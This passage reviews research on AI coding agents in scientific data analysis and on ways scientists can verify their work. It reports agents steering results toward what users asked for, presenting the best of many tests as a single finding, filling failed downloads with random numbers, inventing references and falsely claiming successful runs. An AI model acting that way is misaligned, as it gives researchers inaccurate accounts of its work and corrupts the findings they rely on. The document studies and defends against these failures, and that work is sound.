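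This cannot be the whole explanation, because 18 runs supported the hypothesis in total, so at least six of the eight that stated a rule must have supported it. With neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule supported it. A written rule therefore gave little protection once the user had asked for a particular answer, perhaps because the agent wrote easier rules. The number of plans with strict rules that counted significant results across several survey questions fell from six to two.

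In one run, the agent committed to a rule that counted 16 of 18 effects in the expected direction as support, whether or not they were significant. The 18 effects came from the same surveys and countries, so agreement among them may be weaker evidence than it seems. If the estimates are highly correlated, most of them will point the same way even when there is no effect.

Codex's conclusions changed much less. The share of its estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, which Alizadeh and colleagues interpret as a sign that the request did not steer Codex's choices. The fall is weak evidence for this, because a search for supporting results could also lead Codex to avoid contrary ones. The difference could also be due to chance.

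The earlier draft cautions against treating Claude Code's behaviour as deliberate deception. The agent may simply have followed its instructions more closely than Codex did, though the effect is the same for someone who reads only the conclusion.

### When the prompt only states a belief

The immigration analyses that Miao and colleagues used to calculate m-values came largely from an experiment in which the researchers gave agents opposing beliefs and asked them to analyse the data rigorously. The researchers did not tell the agents to p-hack or to reach a particular result. Besides immigration and the welfare state, the experiment covered the effects of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index.

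For each question, 20 agents had one belief and 20 had the other. After ten rounds of fitting models, each agent chose one of its 100 results as its main finding.

On all four questions, the agents' findings leaned towards their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the average estimates of the two groups of agents differed by 0.020. The difference was 0.028 between human teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data, so the agents' gap was about 72% as large.

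The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The two groups still reported opposing effects, with a gap of 0.008. This is strong evidence that the agents' choices can create a difference even when there is no effect to find.

Agents with different beliefs started with nearly identical results. Their results diverged over the ten rounds as they tried different statistical models, and diverged further when they picked their main finding. For example, agents with a pro-immigration belief more often measured immigration by the number of people arriving, which tended to give positive effects.

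The agents' notes show how this can happen without any obvious misconduct. An anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent found similar small negative associations in simple models. The anti-immigration agent described them as a consistent negative effect. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted them, and decided to adjust for those differences. The adjustment is reasonable, but the agent's belief seems to have influenced whether it made one.

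Reviewing the final analyses did not expose the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and its pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs. A majority of human reviewers approved 31 of a sample of 40. These reviewers saw a summary of each final analysis, not the 99 models that the agent had left out. But even a full record might not help much, because Bertran and colleagues' auditor had one and still rejected sceptical, neutral and enthusiastic runs at almost the same rate.

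### Do the studies agree?

Miao and colleagues did not test explicit requests, but each of the other three studies found that some form of request could change what at least one agent reported. The main exception among the agents is Codex with GPT-5.5.

Findings on the effect of stated beliefs differ. Asher and colleagues found modest shifts, as did Bertran and colleagues. Alizadeh and colleagues found no detectable change in estimates or conclusions, even though they used the same immigration data as Miao and colleagues.

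Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with neutral instructions, as Alizadeh and colleagues did. Miao and colleagues also looked at the single result each agent chose to report, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from a run, including those the agent would have passed over.

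The ten compulsory rounds probably mattered too. The gap in Miao and colleagues' experiment was close to zero after the first round, so agents that stopped there would have appeared almost unbiased. Claude Code also ran many models in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, but nobody required it to keep revising its approach based on earlier results and then choose one winner. None of the studies varied only the length of the search, so this explanation is untested.

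Two other explanations are less convincing. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand in advance, which might have limited the effect of beliefs, but Miao and colleagues still found a similar gap when they did the same. The gap also appeared with Codex running GPT-5.4, so it is not limited to Claude Code. The newer models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested may be harder to sway, but there is no direct comparison.

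Small samples also make the null result on conclusions less reassuring. Claude Code reported support in two of 20 runs, and in five of 20 when the prompt stated a belief. That difference could easily be chance, but it could also be a real rise from 10% to 25%. Reliably detecting a rise of that size would take about 100 runs with each set of instructions.

Most of these experiments also assigned the agent a belief, such as a political opinion. A scientist is more likely to reveal a hope, for example by writing "I expect the drug to help". Revealing a hope tests *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user, while assigning a belief may partly test how well the model plays a role. Bertran and colleagues' enthusiastic persona, which had only a modest effect, comes closest to ordinary use because its instructions mention a manuscript the user is about to submit.

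### When nobody asks

The clearest example of unprompted searching comes from a small test by Kucharski. He simulated data on 100 people, with five demographic characteristics and six kinds of behaviour, all of it random noise, and asked Claude Code whether the data contained any interesting patterns.

Claude Code reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). It also compared the two education groups that differed most and got p = 0.007. Kucharski asked whether the result was robust, given how many comparisons the agent had made. The agent counted about 25 tests, multiplied 0.019 by 25 to get a corrected p-value of 0.475, and withdrew the finding. It also acknowledged that it had picked those two groups after seeing the pattern.

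With 25 independent tests on noise, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 72%, so a false finding was likely. The agent knew how to correct for multiple tests but did not do so until someone challenged it. By the distinction in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, the failure was not simply a lack of ability.

The agent's mistake was to present the best of many results as if it came from a single test. This was not quite p-hacking, because the question invited a search and the agent's first answer did mention that it had examined all the pairs of variables. It is unclear what the agent's correction after the challenge shows. A sycophantic agent might withdraw a real finding just as readily, and Kucharski did not repeat the test on data that contained a true effect.

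In a new session with the same data, Claude Code reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001), and offered explanations for this and two other patterns. The usual correction for multiple tests would not have removed this result, since 25 × 0.0001 is only 0.0025. Either the noise contained a very unlikely pattern by chance, or the agent used a test that did not suit the data. In the first session, the agent had called the link with education its strongest finding, so it had either missed the difference between men and women or calculated it differently.

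An agent may also choose its analysis settings to match a number it already knows. In the materials science benchmark AUTOMAT, one agent picked the temperature range that best matched the accuracy published in the paper it was checking, though nobody had told it to choose the range that way.

There is also evidence that a large search does not always lead to selective reporting. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code with neutral instructions planned about 20 models per run and fitted 53, but it supported the hypothesis in only two of 20 reports. If it had been selecting results that showed an effect, it would probably have supported the hypothesis more often.

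Alizadeh and colleagues asked about one hypothesis, for which "no support" is a complete answer, whereas Kucharski asked for interesting patterns, and an agent that reports none may seem not to have done the job. Open-ended requests may therefore carry more risk, although one dataset and two sessions are not enough to establish this.

Papers that agents write without supervision could provide a larger test. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) introduces an analysis of 651 such papers from the Social Catalyst Lab's APE project. The papers use modern econometric methods to estimate the effects of real programmes and policies. The question in the title is whether the agents p-hack, but the main goal of the analysis was to learn about the papers' rhetoric.

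One sign of p-hacking in a collection of agent-written papers would be many more p-values just below 0.05 than just above it. But the finished papers would not show how many analyses each agent tried and discarded. An agent could also emphasise significant results without running extra tests, because it learned to do so from the published papers in its training data.

### Do agents p-hack less than people?

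A fair comparison would give people and agents the same data, question and reasons to want a significant result. It would record all the analyses they tried and compare these with what they reported. None of these studies did all of this.

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values below 0.05 for 40% of the human teams' significant results, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. These figures are not directly comparable, because the human figure covers only results that teams chose to report, while the agents' figure covers every significant result in their logs that passed review, including those the agents would have left out.

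The agents' figure of 16.7% also follows almost automatically from how the m-value works. The agents' results make up the reference distribution, so about 5% of them must have an m-value below 0.05. These results all lie beyond z = −5.3 or z = 2.9, so they are all significant. The 16.7% therefore reflects only that about 30% of the agents' results were significant (0.05 / 0.167 ≈ 0.30), and does not measure how selectively an agent reports.

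The comparison of opposing beliefs is fairer because it uses reported results on both sides, but the result depends on the measure. The agents' gap was smaller than the human gap in effect size but about nine times as large in z-scores (5.7 compared with 0.6). The human researchers also held their beliefs before the study began, while the agents were given theirs in a prompt and had to fit 100 models.

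The closest comparison between human teams and agents comes from the neutral runs in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment. Eight of 72 human teams (11%) concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy, as did Claude Code in 10% of its reports and Codex in 15%. These rates are too similar, and the samples too small, to show that either the teams or the agents are more selective. The human teams also knew that many others were analysing the same data, which may have made them more careful than they would be with a paper of their own.

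On the same data, human teams with anti-immigration views produced slightly more negative estimates on average than neutral teams (−0.013 compared with −0.001). The agents' averages barely changed when the prompt stated such a belief. This is some evidence that the agents were less affected by beliefs, but the human difference is small too, and both groups of human teams supported the hypothesis equally often (two of 24 teams in each).

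Comparing agents with people also leaves out that a user may be able to get the result they want from an agent that does nothing wrong. Gao and Xiao found that agents with identical neutral instructions can reach different results, so a user can run one repeatedly and keep the report they like. If each run independently has a 10% chance of supporting a hypothesis, the rate among Claude Code's neutral reports, ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one supporting report. The report the user keeps may not mention the other nine runs.

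The same problem arises when a language model labels the data instead of analysing them. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) point out that a researcher can keep adjusting the prompt, the model's settings or the output format until the labels give the desired result. Someone who classified thousands of survey answers this way could run a single, correctly chosen statistical test and still report a p-hacked result.

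## How can scientists check what an agent has done?

The most reliable checks compare an agent's work with an answer the scientist already knows or can get another way. Reading the agent's report catches fewer errors, and asking the agent whether it is right catches fewer still. The table lists seven checks in the order a laboratory would use them.

| Check | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
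|---|---|---|
| Fix the plan and the estimand | The agent tries several outcomes and reports the one with p < 0.05 | The plan itself names an unsuitable test |
| Keep the code and logs | The report claims 50 repeats but the log shows 5 | The log records a bad cut-off that nobody questions |
| Re-run from a clean start | The result depends on a table that no longer exists | A wrong filter removes the same rows again |
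| Shuffle the labels | The test treats cells from one donor as independent | The analysis leaves out everyone over 65 |
| Plant a known signal | The code takes a logarithm twice | Doctors gave the drug to the sickest patients |
| Compare with an independent analysis | A join drops a year of data | Both analysts use the same mislabelled file |
| Ask a domain expert | The result contradicts well-established biology | A wrong number looks plausible |

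### Eight software projects

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues from OpenAI and academic partners, describes how much work such checking takes. In eight projects, mostly in biology, scientists used coding agents to repair, speed up or rewrite research software. One project, RustQC, combined 15 quality-control programs for RNA sequencing into one and cut the running time on a large dataset from more than 15 hours to under 15 minutes.

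In seven of the projects, people put most of their effort into verification. They chose the test data, decided what counted as a correct result and investigated differences. The exception was HI.SIM, a program that simulates DNA reads. Its new version had to produce the same output as the old one, byte for byte, and the agent could test that by itself.

Larger changes were harder to check. The program rustar-aligner, a rewrite of an existing tool that aligns RNA reads to a genome, eventually reached over 99.8% agreement with the original on 10,000 yeast reads. Getting past 90% required tracing individual reads through both programs.

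OpenAI's report summary, *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), states that agents often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, Philip Ewels, who led RustQC, never let the models judge their own accuracy and built a separate set of tests. But tests can be wrong too. In the HelixForge project, a faulty audit reported an imbalance between the two strands of DNA, so the agent changed a correct program.

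The contributors reported their own results, and Li and colleagues did not independently reproduce all of them. OpenAI also sells Codex, which all eight projects used. Still, *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (2026) describes a similar experience, in which plausible but incomplete or incorrect outputs were a worse problem than crashes. Most of the eight projects had an older program to compare with, which a scientist analysing new data usually doesn't have.

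### Before the agent starts

A useful plan states the quantity to be estimated, the rules for excluding data, the statistical test and the result that would count as support. The biologist with the twelve mice might decide to drop a mouse only if it has fewer than five million reads, whichever group it is in. If several plans are defensible, she can commit to reporting a multiverse analysis. She should write the decision rule herself. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents for supporting results, the agents mostly found support, even if they had written their own rule.

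A scientist can also hold back some data for testing. In the field report, a scientist asked an agent to speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes. Early on, the agent proposed fixing the size of some data structures to suit the small development dataset. Testing on separate data can expose such shortcuts. The change the scientist eventually accepted cut the running time by 25.1% on held-back simulated data, but by only 14.7% on real human reads.

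An agent that has a plan may still invent data when something goes wrong. *From FAIR to AWARE*, a paper by Earth scientists, reports that when a download failed, the team's agents sometimes filled in the missing climate variables with random numbers. The team's software now stops the run when this happens. It also checks every citation against the sources the agent retrieved, because agents had invented references.

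1. Before any code runs, a program scans it for known mistakes, such as hard-coded results.
2. The agent uses tested functions that handle units, calendars and missing values correctly. If it bypasses one, the software logs this.
3. During the run, automatic tests check that the values are physically plausible and that totals which should stay constant do so.
4. Reviewer agents from different model families criticise the method, and base their verdicts on re-running the code and on the automatic tests.
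5. The software saves the data versions, code, computing environment and record of tool calls.

For example, the scan can catch an average over a map that isn't weighted by area. On a grid of equal steps in latitude and longitude, a cell at 60° covers half the area of one at the equator. If the equatorial cell is at 30 °C and the cell at 60° is at 0 °C, the plain average is 15 °C, but the correct average is (30 × 1 + 0 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 20 °C. Both averages look reasonable, so a reader might not notice the mistake.

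The best evidence is about limiting agents to validated tools. The team cites a study in which agents solved about 5% of tasks on their first attempt when they wrote their own code, and 82% when they could use only validated tools. However, the study had only seven tasks, all in hydrology.

Automatic checks miss some errors because every file and function involved is valid. One agent subtracted a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather, from a climate model's future temperatures and called the difference climate change. If the model generally runs 1 °C too warm and the true warming is 2 °C, this method gives 3 °C. The usual method subtracts the same model's simulation of the past, which cancels the bias. The team caught the mistake only in review.

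### Keeping a record and running it again

Code alone does not show that a run produced the reported number. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, found that 83% release their code but only 38% release execution records and *seeds*, the starting values for random-number generators. Without the seed, an analysis that splits the mice at random may give a different accuracy each time, and nobody can tell whether any run gave the published figure.

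*Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (Barba, 2026) argues that agents make it easier to maintain tests, records of decisions and a history of code changes. Researchers still have to verify these, because an agent's written reason for a step can be convincing even when the agent did something different.

In a clean re-run, the scientist copies only the raw data and scripts into an empty environment and runs everything from the beginning. She re-runs the code rather than the agent because the agent might choose different steps. A clean re-run exposes results that depend on a variable left in memory or a file that someone edited by hand.

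Re-running the script will not reveal that a value was typed into it, because the same value will appear again. The scientist can test for this by changing the input. If she removes four of the twelve mice and the script still reports exactly 83.27% accuracy, it is probably not calculating that figure from the data.

### Shuffled labels and planted signals

If the biologist randomly labels six of the twelve mice as treated, which she can do in 924 ways, the pipeline should usually find no affected genes. If the drug has a real effect, she should use only the 400 arrangements that put three of the mice that were actually treated in each group, because the others preserve part of the difference. A pipeline that repeatedly lists dozens of genes when the labels are shuffled is producing false findings.

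When a scientist checks a test by shuffling labels, she has to shuffle the right unit. In the study of 6,000 cells from six donors, the faulty t-test gave p < 0.05 for about 78% of genes that the illness did not affect. Shuffling the labels of whole donors would reveal this. Shuffling the labels of individual cells would break the link between a cell's label and its donor, so the false positive rate would fall to about 5% and the test would look sound.

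A pipeline that can never find anything also passes this check, so the next step is to plant an effect and see whether the pipeline recovers it. In the double-logarithm example, the faulty code would report a planted fourfold difference as 1.25-fold, but only if she planted it correctly. The table contained base-2 logarithms, so a fourfold increase raises 8 to 10. If she also mistook the table for raw counts, she would multiply 8 by 4 and get 32. The code would then calculate log₂ 32 − log₂ 8 = 2, report a fourfold difference and pass.

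A project in the field report shows what planted answers can add to other tests. The researchers had GPT-5.2 rewrite bayesm, a package of Bayesian models used in marketing. A Bayesian model starts with a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for each parameter, and updates it with data. A program called a *sampler* then draws many values from the updated distribution, the *posterior*.

The agent also added new samplers, and the researchers compared the average estimates from these with those from an existing sampler. In the early tests on models of consumer choice, all the differences were below the chosen limit of 0.25 posterior standard deviations, but two serious bugs remained.

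One bug made the sampler take small steps where it needed large ones and large steps where it needed small ones. The bug did little harm in the early tests because the parameters had similar ranges. In another model, one parameter's range was about nine times wider than the others', and the sampler did not converge.

The researchers found the other bug with *simulation-based calibration*. They repeatedly drew a true parameter value from the prior, simulated data from it, ran the sampler and recorded where the true value ranked among the sampler's draws. If the sampler is correct, the true value falls in the lowest tenth of the draws in about 10% of repetitions, and likewise for every other tenth. The ranks were uneven, which revealed a bias in a parameter that the comparison of averages had not covered.

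After the repairs, the samplers passed 500 to 1,000 repetitions per model. This shows that they fit the models correctly, but not that the models suit any particular set of customers.

### A second analysis

Scientists can make an independent comparison by giving another analyst or agent the question, the raw data and the plan, but not the original code or results. A different model is best, since copies of the same one tend to make the same choices. Letting agents debate the answer is risky. *From FAIR to AWARE* cites an experiment in which one persuasive agent lowered a group's accuracy while increasing its agreement on wrong answers.

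The scientist also needs a suitable measure of how well a rewrite agrees with the original. In the bayesm project, the first rewrite of a more flexible model made predictions that had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's. But the average estimates for 11 of the 14 coefficients differed by more than the limit of 0.25 standard deviations.

### Expert audits of Kosmos

Experts have checked some agents' reports statement by statement. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from Edison Scientific that analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours. The team took 102 statements from three of the agent's reports and asked scientists to test them with their own analyses or literature searches, without seeing the agent's code or citations. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

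| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Some data analyses marked "refuted" may also have been defensible, since the scientists could use a different method from Kosmos's. Mitchener and colleagues think the interpretations did worse because Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important. They also chose the reports, which they call representative, and nearly half of the team works for the company.

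In an outside audit, *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation, using randomly chosen genes as a baseline. They judged one supported, one uncertain and one false.

The false hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps protect against cancer. Across four cell lines, the correlation was −0.40, the opposite of the predicted direction. About 76% of random sets of five genes gave a correlation at least as strong. This removes the support for the hypothesis, but four cell lines are too few to refute it.

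The uncertain idea was that a set of 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return. An ordinary test of the set's effect gave p = 0.007, but about 37% of random 12-gene sets had an effect at least as large. However, the set ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of random sets did.

For the supported hypothesis, activity of the gene CDO1 correlated at 0.70 with part of the radiation response in 16 breast cancer cell lines. Only 0.39% of random genes did as well. But the audit used the data that Kosmos had already analysed. At that rate, about 78 of 20,000 genes would do as well as CDO1, and an agent that searched for strong correlations would find one of them. New cell lines would be a better test.

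### How many claims to check

A scientist who cannot check every claim can check a random sample. If a share p of the claims is wrong, the chance that 60 randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

If a scientist checks 60 claims and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. If she finds one error, that limit rises to about 8%. To get the limit below 1%, she would need to check 299 claims without finding an error.

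The sample of claims has to be random and should cover each type. Checking sixty correct statements about data would not show whether Kosmos's interpretations are correct. The scientist should also check the main conclusion separately, because it could be wrong even if the average error rate is low.

### How well people notice errors

The sampling calculation assumes that the checker notices every error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught only 44% of the errors that researchers had planted. They caught 55% of the largest errors but 29% of the smallest. If a scientist also noticed 44% of wrong claims, finding no errors in a sample of 60 claims would only put the error rate below 0.049 / 0.44 ≈ 11%. This figure is only an illustration, because reviewing ratings of videos is a different task from checking an analysis.

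*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) asked marketing and sales professionals to find mistakes in AI-written data analyses, after warning them repeatedly that the AI often makes mistakes. The participants often missed critical flaws, including many that required no technical knowledge to spot. Dividing the analysis into clear steps and listing alternatives helped, but many participants still struggled to reason through the steps and alternatives.

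Specialists catch some serious problems. Reviewers in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) flagged invented data and false claims of successful execution in agents' reports. One reviewer objected that an agent had run 159 tests without correcting for multiple testing.

However, specialists often disagree. In Miao and colleagues' work on opposing beliefs, reviewers with PhD-level training agreed only weakly on which analyses had major errors (AC1 = 0.30, on the same scale as Cohen's kappa). Experts can also make the same mistake as the AI. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists gave more weight to an inaccurate AI estimate when it matched their own initial error.

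Hugie and colleagues watched ten biologists use Claude Science, an Anthropic tool for scientific analysis, on their own tissue images. All ten inspected images to judge the results. Eight had trouble following what the agent was doing while it worked. One biologist wanted to check whether the software had drawn cell boundaries correctly and needed to see them over the actual tissue. The agent supplied static plots and counts, so the biologist opened the data in a separate image viewer. Getting that view to work took 24 minutes from the first failed attempt.

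### Language models as auditors

An LLM auditor can read far more than a person can, but it misses errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker for published AI papers. People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged (83.2%), but it found only 60% of 90 planted mistakes. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested several systems on 100 planted errors, and all of them missed the same seven. That test did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged nearly everything could have done well. The planted errors may also differ from those in real papers.

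An auditor may be more useful for deciding what a person should check first. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), software ranked the entries in a simulated scientific database by how suspicious they looked. About 15% of the entries were wrong. Reviewing the most suspicious 10% found 64% of the errors, close to the maximum of 67%, whereas reviewing a random 10% would find 10%.

The errors that the software missed were mostly plausible values, so a laboratory still needs to check a random sample to estimate how many errors remain. For numbers in an agent's report, the checker that compares each number's context with the agent's files can do some of the sorting. Even with access to the full record, the auditor in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* could not remove the influence of the instructions.

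### Experiments designed to refute a claim

Fa and Culjak argue that agents produce plausible findings faster than scientists can verify them. They propose that every claim made with an agent's help should come with serious attempts to refute it, and should count as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. They see little excuse for leaving out the attempts, because an agent can run them as easily as it ran the original analysis.

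Suppose an agent concludes that the drug in the mouse study activates a certain gene. The treated mice might have eaten less, and hunger might activate the gene. If nobody recorded how much they ate, no reanalysis can separate the two explanations. The biologist could give untreated mice the same smaller meals. If the gene became just as active in them, eating less would be enough to explain the result without a direct effect of the drug.

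Fa and Culjak's own demonstration is weaker than it looks. One agent found a small link between vitamin D and depression, and they asked another to find no link in the same survey. The second agent estimated that the depression score changed by +0.005 points for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, with a confidence interval from −0.050 to 0.060. This interval includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045, so the two results are compatible. The second estimate is mainly less precise, although someone who read only the conclusions would think the two agents disagreed.

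The demonstration also reveals a problem with the proposal. An agent told to refute a claim can search for an analysis in which the effect disappears, just as one told to support the claim can search for an analysis that shows the effect. Attempts at refutation therefore need a plan and a decision rule too.

POPPER, an agent system that Fa and Culjak cite, partly addresses this by controlling the rate of false positives over a series of tests. It converts each p-value to an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. One standard conversion is e = 1 / (2√p), so p = 0.01 gives e = 5. The e-values are then multiplied together, so two such tests give 25. If there is no effect, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, provided each e-value is valid given the earlier results.

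In expert comparisons, POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians and took less time. But it only analyses existing databases, so it could not run the experiment with smaller meals. Fa and Culjak go too far when they call experiments the only way to narrow the possibilities, since tests with shuffled labels and random genes can expose unsupported claims without new measurements. Their argument is strongest for questions about cause, where existing data may fit several explanations equally well.

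### Review time and disclosure

An average Kosmos report contains three or four findings, each with about 25 claims. If an expert needed 30 minutes per claim, checking 60 claims would take 30 hours, more than twice as long as Kosmos's longest runs. This could still be worthwhile, because academic groups that worked with Mitchener and colleagues estimated that the findings from one long run would have taken them about six months, although they did not measure this.

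Journals and ethics bodies agree that an AI tool cannot be an author and that people remain accountable for the work, according to *From FAIR to AWARE*. Authors' statements about their use of AI can be brief. The Earth scientists say they used Claude and ChatGPT to improve the language and get feedback on drafts, and they take responsibility for the content. Hugie and colleagues say Claude helped them combine their interview notes.

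Readers can learn from such statements where AI was involved, but can't use them to check an analysis. The Earth scientists want journals to extend their rules on sharing data and code to require the full execution record and validation test results for agent-run analyses. They cite an experiment in which an LLM-based classifier detected planted problems in research methods with 55% accuracy from the paper alone, and 82% when it also had the logs and code. Fa and Culjak want publishers to require a package that reviewers can run, and to encourage reviewers to use an agent to try to refute the main claim.
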